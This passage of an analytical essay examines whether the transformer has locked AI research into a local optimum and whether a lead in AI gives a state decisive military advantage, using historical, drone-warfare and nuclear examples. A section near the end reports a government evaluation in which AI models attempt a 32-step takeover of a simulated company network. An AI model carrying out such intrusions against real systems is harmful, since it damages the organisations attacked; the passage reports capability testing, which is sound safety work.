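With these numbers, a single year of funding would have been enough to reach the threshold. If funding starts later, the challenger needs longer to catch up, because the incumbent has extended its lead in the meantime. If the funding started after four years, the challenger would need another 7.4 years to overtake the incumbent, so it would move ahead more than 11 years after the start instead of after about four.

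The example assumes that both rates of improvement stay constant, which rarely happens in practice. If the challenger slowed to the incumbent's 20 per cent after two years, it would stay at 63 per cent of the incumbent's level. If the incumbent used the money it had kept from the challenger to improve by 25 per cent a year, the challenger would need five years to overtake it. Young technologies often improve quickly because the easy discoveries come first, so a high initial rate doesn't guarantee success. The funding rule shuts out challengers that would have failed as well as the one that would have won, and nobody can tell afterwards which one would have won.

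### What keeps alternatives alive

A funder can avoid this trap by looking at how fast an approach improves as well as how good it is. That takes at least two measurements some time apart, and enough money to continue the work between them. Suppose 20 approaches all start at 40, and 19 of them improve by 10 per cent a year while one improves by 50 per cent. After a year the 19 are at 44 and the other is at 60. The funder can then drop the 19, having paid for one year of work on each instead of four.

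In practice, measurements are noisier than this, and Arthur recognised that even a public authority willing to explore less popular technologies would face a hard choice. Disappointing early results can rationally lead it to abandon the approach that would have turned out best. Exploring for longer improves the odds of finding a better design but doesn't guarantee it.

Special uses can also support an approach that isn't yet good enough for general use. In *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024), Levinthal discusses Clayton Christensen's research on disk drives and observes that customers in different markets valued the same combination of cost, capacity, weight and power consumption very differently. A small drive that was useless in a large computer could be just what a maker of portable computers needed. In cotton spinning, the ring frame and the spinning mule shared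 the market until the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient but worked only with a narrow range of cotton grades, so manufacturers with other grades kept using the mule.

The submarine was a niche of this kind for the light-water reactor, which later became the dominant design. A military that pays for unusual requirements, such as AI that runs on very little power or learns from very few examples, may therefore sustain an alternative long enough for it to compete elsewhere. It may equally give a head start to a design that suits nobody else.

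Rivals who decide separately provide another safeguard. In Arthur's model, a single market with evenly matched technologies always ends up with one of them. If five countries each had a separate market, all five would choose the same technology only about 6 per cent of the time. A technology that lost in one country could then improve in another. The victor in a war can forbid a defeated enemy to develop weapons at all, whereas the maker of a successful keyboard can't stop anyone from designing another. Short of such a defeat, though, a state losing with an inferior copy of the leader's system has a strong reason to try something else.

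This safeguard works only if the rivals search in different places. Followers in AI can close a gap by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff or training on its models' answers, all of which lead them towards the leader's design. They resemble the fast learners in March's model, who soon know everything the organisation knows and share all its mistakes, so five developers who copy one another may offer little more variety than one.

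## Whether the transformer has crowded out other approaches

Most developers of language models now use the transformer, which makes it the obvious candidate for Payne's local optimum. It is holding back something better only if a better alternative exists and researchers are neglecting that alternative because of the transformer's success. Researchers can test whether an alternative is better, at least on a small scale, and can count papers and investment to see whether it is neglected. Whether the transformer's success caused the neglect depends on what researchers would have done without the transformer, which nobody can observe.

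### Why the transformer suited existing chips

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, most language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word, so it can't process the thousandth word until it has finished the first 999. A transformer uses an operation called attention to compare the words of a text with one another directly, instead of keeping a running summary.

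For each word, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the other words' keys to decide how relevant they are, then averages their values, giving more weight to the relevant words. If the tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, the result is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each key and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

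During training the whole text is available, so a computer can work on every row at once, and most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, do this very well because they carry out many simple calculations in parallel. But a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons.

The transformer was apparently designed to suit GPUs. Buteau's *Lessons from Llion Jones* lists designing for hardware among the points that Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, made in a talk about its history. But speed on GPUs can't fully explain the transformer's success. It also learns more from each calculation, since it needed far less compute than the LSTM, a recurrent network, in experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues.

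### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) named a suspected effect of computing hardware on which AI research ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her example of a possible loser is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. Its inventors wanted to correct weaknesses of ordinary image networks, such as their difficulty with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on GPUs and similar chips, so researchers can't easily find out whether a large one would work well.

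Chip makers have little reason to support alternatives to the transformer. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and a chip pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore improve chips for the model designs their customers already use. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips of 2025, for example, doubled the speed of a step in the transformer's attention calculation.

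Programmers then write software for those chips. FlashAttention, a library that Tri Dao and colleagues first released in 2022, arranges the attention calculation to suit the memory of a GPU, and later versions target particular generations of Nvidia chips. Anyone who chooses a transformer for a new purpose can reuse all this work. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) traces the spread of transformer components through the code of 55,997 GitHub projects, from language software in 2018 to computer vision by 2020. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) found from keywords in recent papers that diffusion image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, have also moved from an older kind of network to transformers.

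Inventors complete the feedback loop by designing new architectures to fit the chips. In 2023 Dao and Albert Gu proposed Mamba, a state-space model. Like a recurrent network, it keeps a running summary of fixed size, but a computer can train it in parallel. A year later they redesigned it to do more of its work by multiplying tables of numbers, as the transformer does. This made its core two to eight times as fast on a GPU, which helped it compete with the transformer.

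*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model fills in or corrects many words at once instead of writing them in order. But text diffusion is a poor example, because most such models contain a transformer and run well on the same chips.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms that create a market for chips not yet widely available. This has worked for modest departures from the usual design. Hooker noted early chips for sparse networks, which save computation by skipping connections whose weight is zero. The strategy is much less promising for an approach that needs a completely different chip, because somebody has to pay for the chip before anyone knows whether the approach works.

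### Measures of how much AI research has narrowed

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, searched 1.84 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, for signs of lock-in. They selected the AI papers, used a statistical model to sort the abstracts into topics, and measured diversity in three ways. The first measure, balance, depends on how evenly papers are spread over the topics. The second, the Rao-Stirling index, also accounts for how different the topics are. If pᵢ is topic i's share of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, the index is the sum of pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ over all pairs. A field divided equally between two closely related topics therefore scores lower than one divided equally between two unrelated topics. The third, Weitzman's measure, adds up distances regardless of each topic's popularity, so an approach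 with only a handful of followers still counts.

Two measures of diversity, balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from about 2017. Weitzman's measure levelled off at different times depending on how the researchers calculated distance. Papers with company authors were more influential than the rest and less diverse on every measure. The data end in August 2020 and are clearer evidence that diversity had stopped growing than that it was declining.

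Later studies disagree about when the narrowing began. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and calculated the Gini coefficient of topic size, which is 0 if all topics are the same size and approaches 1 if one topic contains nearly all the papers. The coefficient fell until about 2012 and then rose. Zhou and colleagues therefore found that research was becoming more concentrated between 2012 and 2017, when Klinger and colleagues found it was becoming more diverse. The conflict may arise because Zhou and colleagues used journal and conference papers, while Klinger and colleagues used preprints.

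*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) dates the change to 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. In 7.2 million computer-science papers, the Gini coefficient of keywords, a measure of how concentrated they are, was flat from 1990 until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. The paper concludes that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one would have come. But *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pairs of papers differ in vocabulary and found that computer-science papers had been growing more alike at a nearly constant rate since 2015. Because this trend began before the transformer, the transformer can't be its only cause.

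Both studies cover the whole of computer science, so they partly measure AI's growth relative to other subjects. Lu and colleagues report that AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 per cent to over 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025. Similar wording can also make research look less varied than it is. Bekkerman and colleagues found that an apparent loss of variety in biomedical research came largely from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. They removed these passages from biomedical papers only, although computer-science papers had also adopted a more uniform structure.

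Du and colleagues conclude the opposite, that AI research is broadening. They tracked the entropy of topics, a measure of how evenly papers are spread across them, in 13,388 popular papers from May 2023 to April 2026. Entropy stayed at around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. This is weak evidence, because the topic labels were generated by a language model, often with several names for one topic. The data also begin after most of the narrowing that the other studies describe.

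At five leading AI conferences, the number of papers on subjects other than language models has grown, but their share of the total has fallen. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found that fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19 per cent of the total. The number of papers without such a keyword almost doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025.

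Payne's claim is about designs, and none of these studies counts them. Researchers could study hundreds of topics and use a transformer for all of them. *Citations Are Late* (2026) does count designs, in papers on language processing. Recurrent models peaked at 43 per cent in 2016 and fell to 7 per cent by 2022, while transformers rose from nothing to 47 per cent. By that measure, the transformer in 2022 was barely more dominant than recurrent models had been at their peak. It may well have become more dominant since.

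### Researchers who think the field is stuck

Llion Jones is among the strongest critics of the transformer's dominance. In October 2025 he told a conference in San Francisco that the technology's power and flexibility had "stopped us from looking for better", VentureBeat reports. He compared this to the last years of recurrent networks, when researchers worked hard on small improvements that the transformer soon made irrelevant. He blamed pressure from investors and competition between researchers, who have to assume that three or four other groups are working on the same idea. The transformer, by contrast, came from people at Google who had time to experiment and no instructions from management.

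He has since qualified this. In an interview with MUFG, a Japanese bank, he said that he had not become "anti-Transformer" and that research on transformers was still producing major advances, for instance in programming. He complains that too few people work on the remaining problems.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He accepts that they are useful for writing code but thinks they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He objects that they predict words without understanding the physical world and have no lasting memory. He wants to build world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions.

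LeCun objects mainly to the task that developers train models to do, not to the transformer itself. His own approach, JEPA, trains a network to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every detail, and his former team at Meta built versions of it with transformers. If he is right, the industry is stuck on predicting text, and replacing attention would not help. Both men run or chair companies that will profit if they are right, though they presumably founded those companies because they held these views.

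The usual reply is that the present approach keeps working. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that methods that make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human insight. After VentureBeat wrote in 2025 of mounting evidence that larger transformers might be reaching diminishing returns, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising as fast as before.

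This is a good reason for a company to stay with what it has. It is a poorer answer to Llion Jones, because a design can improve every year and still be worse than one that nobody has developed. Outsiders also can't be sure how much of the recent progress came from standard transformers, because the leading companies keep their best designs secret.

### How earlier favourites lost their place

Transformers are neural networks, an approach that was itself once neglected. Researchers had invented most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but Hooker writes that deep networks took three decades to gain wide acceptance. Until the mid-1980s, most mainstream AI research used symbolic methods, in which people write down facts and rules for a computer to apply. The field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited rules much better than networks. Ordinary processors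 also suited networks poorly because they handled instructions largely one after another, and too few customers bought the special chips that engineers built for neural networks.

Researchers never entirely neglected neural networks. Zhou and colleagues found that the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, was the most popular topic in AI papers in the early 1990s before it gradually lost its lead. Its successors' prospects improved because of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that computer gamers had paid for. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

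It is hard to tell how much sooner the revival would have come with better chips. If computing power doubled every two years, chips ten times better suited to neural networks would have brought it forward by a little under seven years, and even chips a hundred times better suited by only about 13. The networks also needed large collections of images and text, which hardly existed before the internet. The hardware lottery probably explains only part of the long delay.

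Other methods faded quickly once neural networks started winning. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other methods lost their following around 2014, partly because standard tests reward accuracy above all else. A neural network's accuracy rises reliably with more data and compute, whereas some rivals had strengths that the tests didn't measure. The same preference for measurable results later helped the transformer displace recurrent networks within about five years, even though most researchers had been working on recurrent networks. The transformer also suited the existing chips better. Its rise shows that a new approach can displace a dominant one if it fits the hardware, but not whether an approach that fits the hardware poorly could do the same.

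A defeated approach can also absorb the winner's method. In September 2020, after AlphaZero had defeated Stockfish, Stockfish's developers supplemented its hand-written formulas for judging positions with a neural network of a type that the programmer Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. This network was small enough to run on an ordinary processor, whereas AlphaZero's was large and ran on special chips, and Stockfish kept its own way of searching through millions of moves. Against its predecessor, the new version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost, and Stockfish has dominated computer chess since.

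Stockfish lost to AlphaZero, which searched quite differently, but Stockfish's search method survived and became part of a stronger program. Its developers removed the last of its hand-written formulas in 2024. But copying was easy in this case because AlphaZero's creators had published their method and volunteers could test new versions of Stockfish on their own computers. A state that had just lost a war to a secret system would be in a much worse position.

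### The rivals at equal compute

Researchers test whether a better alternative already exists by training different designs with the same amount of compute and comparing the results. The most successful rivals so far replace most of a transformer's attention layers with state-space layers or with a variant called linear attention. Both keep a fixed-size summary of the text, so a text ten times as long takes them about ten times as much computation, while standard attention takes about a hundred times as much.

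In 2024, Nvidia researchers trained several models with eight billion weights on the same data. A pure state-space model did well on many tests but was worse than the transformer at retrieving exact details, such as one person's number from a long phone book, because it keeps only a fixed-size summary of what it has read. A hybrid in which only 7 per cent of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. The researchers predicted that the hybrid could also generate text up to eight times as fast.

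Moonshot AI reported in October 2025 that its own hybrid model, which uses full attention in one of every four layers, was about 1.16 times as efficient in training as full attention. On very long texts, it generated text up to six times as fast. A 2024 comparison found that text diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute to predict text equally well.

| Design | Training compute needed to match a transformer |
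|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 8 to 29 times as much |
| Text diffusion (2024) | about 16 times as much |
| Hybrid with linear attention (2025) | about 0.86 times as much |

The rows come from separate experiments that used different transformers for comparison and models much smaller than the leading ones, so they are only roughly comparable. Text diffusion also looks better when text is scarce, since later experiments found that it gains more from repeated training on the same text. That could become important if developers run out of new text while they still have chips to train on.

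On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the hybrid's advantage in training would gain the developer only roughly one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or less than a month's progress at recent rates. Its speed on long texts is worth more, particularly to a company that runs AI agents for hours at a time. But a model that keeps a quarter of its attention layers is more a revised transformer than a replacement for it, so its adoption would be evidence that the field can improve the transformer, but not that it can move to a different design.

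World models are harder to judge because they are meant to do different things from language models, and no equal-compute comparison covers both. Their developers have still raised large sums. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first round at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised another $1 billion. Companies working on new architectures for language have raised less. Liquid AI, which develops small, efficient models, raised $250 million in December 2024, and Inception, which builds text diffusion models, raised $50 million in November 2025.

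A billion dollars would pay for about three training runs at $300 million each. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reports that AMI Labs had only about a dozen employees at the time, and that its investors included Nvidia, which earns a great deal from chips for language models. Evidently, some investors support an approach before it has nearly caught up. But the $50 million for text diffusion would not pay for even one such run, so some alternatives can't yet be tested at the size where they would have to compete.

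### Whether the transformer's success is the cause

Even when a developer explains why it gave up an alternative, the cause can be hard to establish. MiniMax released a model in January 2025 that used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, but its M2 model that October used full attention throughout. Its engineers said that the earlier design was worse at multi-step reasoning, which became clear only at larger scale, and that the software for linear attention was less mature. The weakness in reasoning is a good reason to prefer the transformer, but the software gap is a result of the transformer's earlier success, since programmers had spent years improving the tools for full attention.

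Researchers can partly separate a rival's own weaknesses from its poor fit with current chips by measuring both the calculations and the hours it needs. If it learns as much as a transformer from each calculation but takes five times as long on a GPU, the chip is slowing it down, and a different chip might help. Capsule networks may be such a case. If a rival instead needs 16 times as many calculations, as text diffusion did, chips are not the main problem.

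On this evidence, the transformer does not fit Payne's description well. The best-tested rivals are either only slightly better or clearly worse, and the slightly better ones are spreading. Nvidia, for example, has since used hybrids in models it released to the public. Investors have funded world models generously, but some other ideas get very little. The transformer's success has probably made the neglect of such ideas worse through its influence on chips, software and the choice of tests, although computer-science research was already becoming more uniform before 2017.

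A comparison at equal compute also favours whichever design people have worked on longest. Thousands of researchers have refined the transformer since 2017, and nobody knows how well capsule networks would perform after the same amount of work. Neural networks might have lost a fair comparison on many tasks in 1995, and a funder who relied on the result would have dropped the approach that later won.

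## From a better algorithm to military advantage

A state with the best AI may gain little from it in war if its armed forces are slow to use it or its rivals catch up first. Britain and the United States ran into both problems with earlier military technologies in which they had leads of about three and four years.

### HMS Dreadnought

The Royal Navy commissioned the battleship HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. She could fire eight heavy guns to one side, twice as many as other battleships of the time, and her steam turbines let her sustain almost 21 knots. Older battleships typically made 15 to 18 knots and risked breaking down if they kept up full speed for long. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), she immediately made all other battleships obsolete.

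Germany commissioned its first equivalent in October 1909, and the United States completed two in early 1910, so Britain had such ships to itself for a little under three years. Britain led because its shipyards were faster, not because it had a better idea. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicised the design in 1903, and Japan began a similar ship five months before Britain did but ran short of guns. *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) explains that the British navy had relied on its shipyards for decades. The navy let other countries take the risk of trying something new and, if the result looked good, built its own version faster than the inventor could.

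Britain fought no major war in those three years, so it used the lead only to build more ships. Critics complained that Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, had thrown away a large advantage in older battleships. According to The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete*, Britain was now only one ship ahead in the class that mattered, and by 1910 even Brazil had more powerful battleships. British yards had built Brazil's ships. A leader in AI could do itself similar damage, because the country with the most crewed fighter aircraft has the most to lose from software that makes them obsolete.

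Britain stayed ahead by having more ships. When war broke out in 1914, it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) and Germany had 17. Under Lanchester's square law, this gave Britain nearly three times Germany's fighting strength if the ships were equally good. Yet at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where 37 such British ships met 21 German ones, neither side won decisively. The British lost more ships, but the German fleet escaped to port and Britain kept control of the North Sea.

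### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had the bomb.

The United States used its nuclear monopoly in war only in August 1945, when it dropped two bombs on Japan. Japan surrendered within days, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war that same week contributed. American policy was then to lock in the advantage by building more bombs, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). As the gap narrowed, the United States and the Soviet Union both sought a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

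The monopoly did not let the United States control Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The Americans defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet invasion of western Europe, but nobody has shown that Stalin was planning one.

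These results were modest partly because the United States had very few bombs (nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948). The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war, although some people urged them to strike while they could. The episode is therefore better evidence of what a government was willing to do with a monopoly than of what it could have done.

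It also shows that a country can overestimate its lead. Shortly before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date was 1953. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, explains differences of this kind with his adoption capacity theory. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and reorganisation it demands. Expensive hardware with no commercial use spreads slowly. So does anything that changes what an armed force regards as its main task or threatens its highest-status members.

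Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and mainly wanted aircraft to spot targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and learned to use carriers as floating airfields. Fisher was similarly disappointed by how the Admiralty used his battlecruisers. As Ross describes, he meant them to race to trouble anywhere in the empire, but the Admiralty attached them to the main battle fleet, where they had to slow down and face ships with much thicker armour. Three of them blew up at Jutland. In the mid-nineteenth century, all the European armies got railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them effectively.

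Horowitz expected armed forces to adopt some kinds of AI easily and resist others. Software that sorts through drone footage helps an air force do what it already does. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten fighter pilots, who dominate the US Air Force. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) likewise holds that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology.

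We can combine this with the lag between AI developers. The leader's forces have a new capability to themselves for

lag + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose the follower is four months behind, roughly the average for open-weight models in early 2026. If both armies need two years to put a new system into service, the leader's army has it four months before the follower's. If the follower needs only one year, its army has the system eight months before the leader's. A difference in adoption time could easily outweigh the leads AI companies have had over one another.

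### Skill on the battlefield

The political scientist Stephen Biddle puts more weight on how troops fight. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that since 1918 armies have done well by dispersing, hiding, using cover and coordinating different weapons, and that better weapons mostly help against armies that do these things badly.

Suppose a new targeting system destroys 90 per cent of the vehicles it can see, up from 60 per cent with the old system. It destroys 12 per cent of hidden vehicles, up from 10 per cent.

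| Army under attack | Losses to the old system | Losses to the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, with 80 per cent of vehicles exposed | 50% | 74% |
| Skilled, with 10 per cent of vehicles exposed | 15% | 20% |

Because of the same improvement, the unskilled army loses an extra 24 per cent of its vehicles, while the skilled army loses only an extra 5 per cent. Biddle used this kind of interaction to explain why the American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 in the 1991 Gulf War. In simulations of one tank battle, the Americans suffered far heavier losses when they lacked their advanced equipment, but also when the Iraqis avoided their worst mistakes.

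If Biddle is right, an army with marginally better AI would rout a badly trained opponent but gain little against a well-trained one. But his argument holds only if hiding still works. If AI could combine so many sensors that the new system destroyed 50 per cent of hidden vehicles, the skilled army in the example would lose 54 per cent of its vehicles. That would be a large advance in detection, not a small lead over a rival's system.

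### The slow spread of electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, think AI is more like electricity than like the nuclear weapons and submarines people compare it with. AI and electricity are general-purpose technologies. They have far more uses than those weapons, and each use depends on other inventions, new skills and changes in organisation. Such technologies also strengthen armed forces indirectly, by making industry more productive. Ding and Dafoe predict that AI's largest military effects will come only after decades.

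Electricity fits this pattern. Practical generators appeared in the 1870s, and the British navy began firing guns electrically in the same decade, but by 1914 only about half its battle fleet had centrally directed firing. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took some fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw being within reach of headquarters as a threat to their authority at sea. Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938.

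Even experts predicted the uses of electricity badly. Newspapers and inventors imagined electric rays that would destroy armies, but the real advances were mostly in communications. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

To see who gains most, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia. Russia was ahead in some narrow uses of electricity, such as electric mines, but it had few electrical engineers and imported essential parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army had hardly any signalling equipment, and the Germans listened in on its orders and captured about 100,000 men. Yet Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills. General backwardness is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference.

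For AI, they conclude that a large supply of ordinary engineers will matter more to an army than star researchers or the best systems. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s. They criticise Payne for expecting significant effects in the short to medium term.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case is not much to base a timetable on, and they note some evidence that the wait for the benefits of new general-purpose technologies has become shorter. Their timetable is also for the full effect across a whole force. Radio mattered at Tannenberg decades before every aircraft had one, so AI could decide a particular battle long before armed forces finish adopting it.

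### Why software might be different

The strongest reply to all three theories is that people can copy software. A shipyard that has built one Dreadnought needs many months to build the next, but an air force with a thousand drones that already carry suitable computers could install better piloting software on all of them overnight. Horowitz, writing about how AI might spread between countries, points out that a remotely piloted Reaper and an autonomous one would look identical from outside, since the difference is in the software. Training the software takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less.

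AI could also shorten the delays that Ding and Dafoe describe. The US Navy had to train thousands of people to use electricity. A sufficiently capable AI could teach people to use it, write the programs that connect it to old equipment, and test new tactics in simulation. The adoption times in the formula above would then shrink towards zero, and the leader's forces would be ahead for about as long as its AI was.

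This reply works best where the equipment is already in place. Software can't give a drone a longer range, and better piloting software doesn't help an army that has no drones. Commanders also need to trust an update before they rely on it in combat, and testing might miss a serious weakness, as the Go program KataGo shows. The evidence of rapid adoption comes mostly from AI companies such as Anthropic, where AI is easier to adopt than almost anywhere else.

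Copying also helps rivals. A rival that steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas one that stole the design of Dreadnought would still have needed a shipyard to build the ship.

### Quality and numbers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap drones against better weapons. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the damage and destruction of Russian equipment. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the small attack drones that Ukrainian pilots steered by video link failed to reach their targets. Small drones still became the most destructive weapon on the battlefield because Ukraine could build them in enormous numbers.

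Large numbers of weapons can also overwhelm very good defences. If a defender has 100 interceptor missiles that hit 95 per cent of the time and the attacker sends 200 drones, at least 100 drones get through. Perfect missiles would stop only about five more, and the attacker can always send more drones. Russia has used waves of cheap long-range drones in this way, and Ukraine has responded with cheap interceptor drones.

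But better software can make up for having fewer drones. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that letting drones steer themselves for the last part of the flight raises their hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This is mainly because jamming the radio link no longer stops them. At the middle of each range, an army needs about seven ordinary drones per hit, but only 1.3 self-steering ones. The self-steering drone is therefore cheaper per hit as long as its price is less than five times that of an ordinary one.

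This is the best evidence from Ukraine in Payne's favour, although a fivefold improvement is hardly marginal. An opponent can also remove this advantage. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress that the American Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had learned to jam it. Both armies also got round jamming without using AI, by steering drones through a long optical fibre that unwinds behind them.

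Neither Russia nor Ukraine had turned a technical advantage into a breakthrough by early 2025. Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that losses in Ukraine were comparable to those in the world wars because both armies kept adapting. However, the war is not a test of how a force far ahead in AI would perform, because Russia and Ukraine bought many of the same commercial parts and copied each other's ideas within months.

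### A simulated attack on a computer network

Cyber operations come closest to directly testing Payne's claim, because an attacker with a better model needs no new ships or aircraft. Britain's AISI built a simulated company network in which an AI system must complete 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, to take complete control.

| Model | Result in AISI's simulation | Reported |
|---|---|---|
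| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of the 32 steps on average | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | May 2026 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. For an attacker who needs control of the whole network, a system that stops halfway is worth far less than half as much as one that finishes. Small improvements therefore matter a great deal when a model is close to finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would double the share of attempts it finishes, from 30 to 60 per cent.

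Anthropic was alone above the threshold for only about a month before an OpenAI model matched its first result. Each model made ten attempts, which is too few to rank the models that finished. If GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would still put Mythos Preview ahead by 6 to 3 or more nearly one time in five.

The simulation also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A real defender could use a similar model to find its own weaknesses, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. AISI's results therefore show that a better model can cross a threshold that its predecessor could not, but not that it would beat an equally modern defence.

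However, a month's lead might be enough if the attacker can use it to gain something lasting or do permanent damage. A state that broke into a rival's military networks while ahead could stay hidden there after the rival caught up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already broken into its systems.

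### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder could keep this position indefinitely. None of the evidence so far comes close to showing such a lead, but people who expect one are thinking of AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work.

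They expect such AI to take over most labour, including scientific research, so that the leader's technology and economy advance much faster than everyone else's. The leader could then build weapons that its rivals cannot match. It might locate their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, leaving them unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The first to gain such an advantage would not need to fight, because its rivals could not resist.

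Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would be enough to gain a decisive advantage. Progress may consist of many steps, none of which gives such an advantage over a rival one step behind. An AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, yet gain little over one at level 29. The leading AI companies have been only months apart on public tests, so the argument for a decisive advantage depends on a lead that helps the leader pull further ahead, or one that the leader conceals.

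Theft would make a large lead even harder to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level protects a company against the best efforts of a powerful state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. A thief would still need the chips and skills to run the stolen model, but a rival government might well have both.

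### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to domination because the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them. Suppose a state has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors |
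|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
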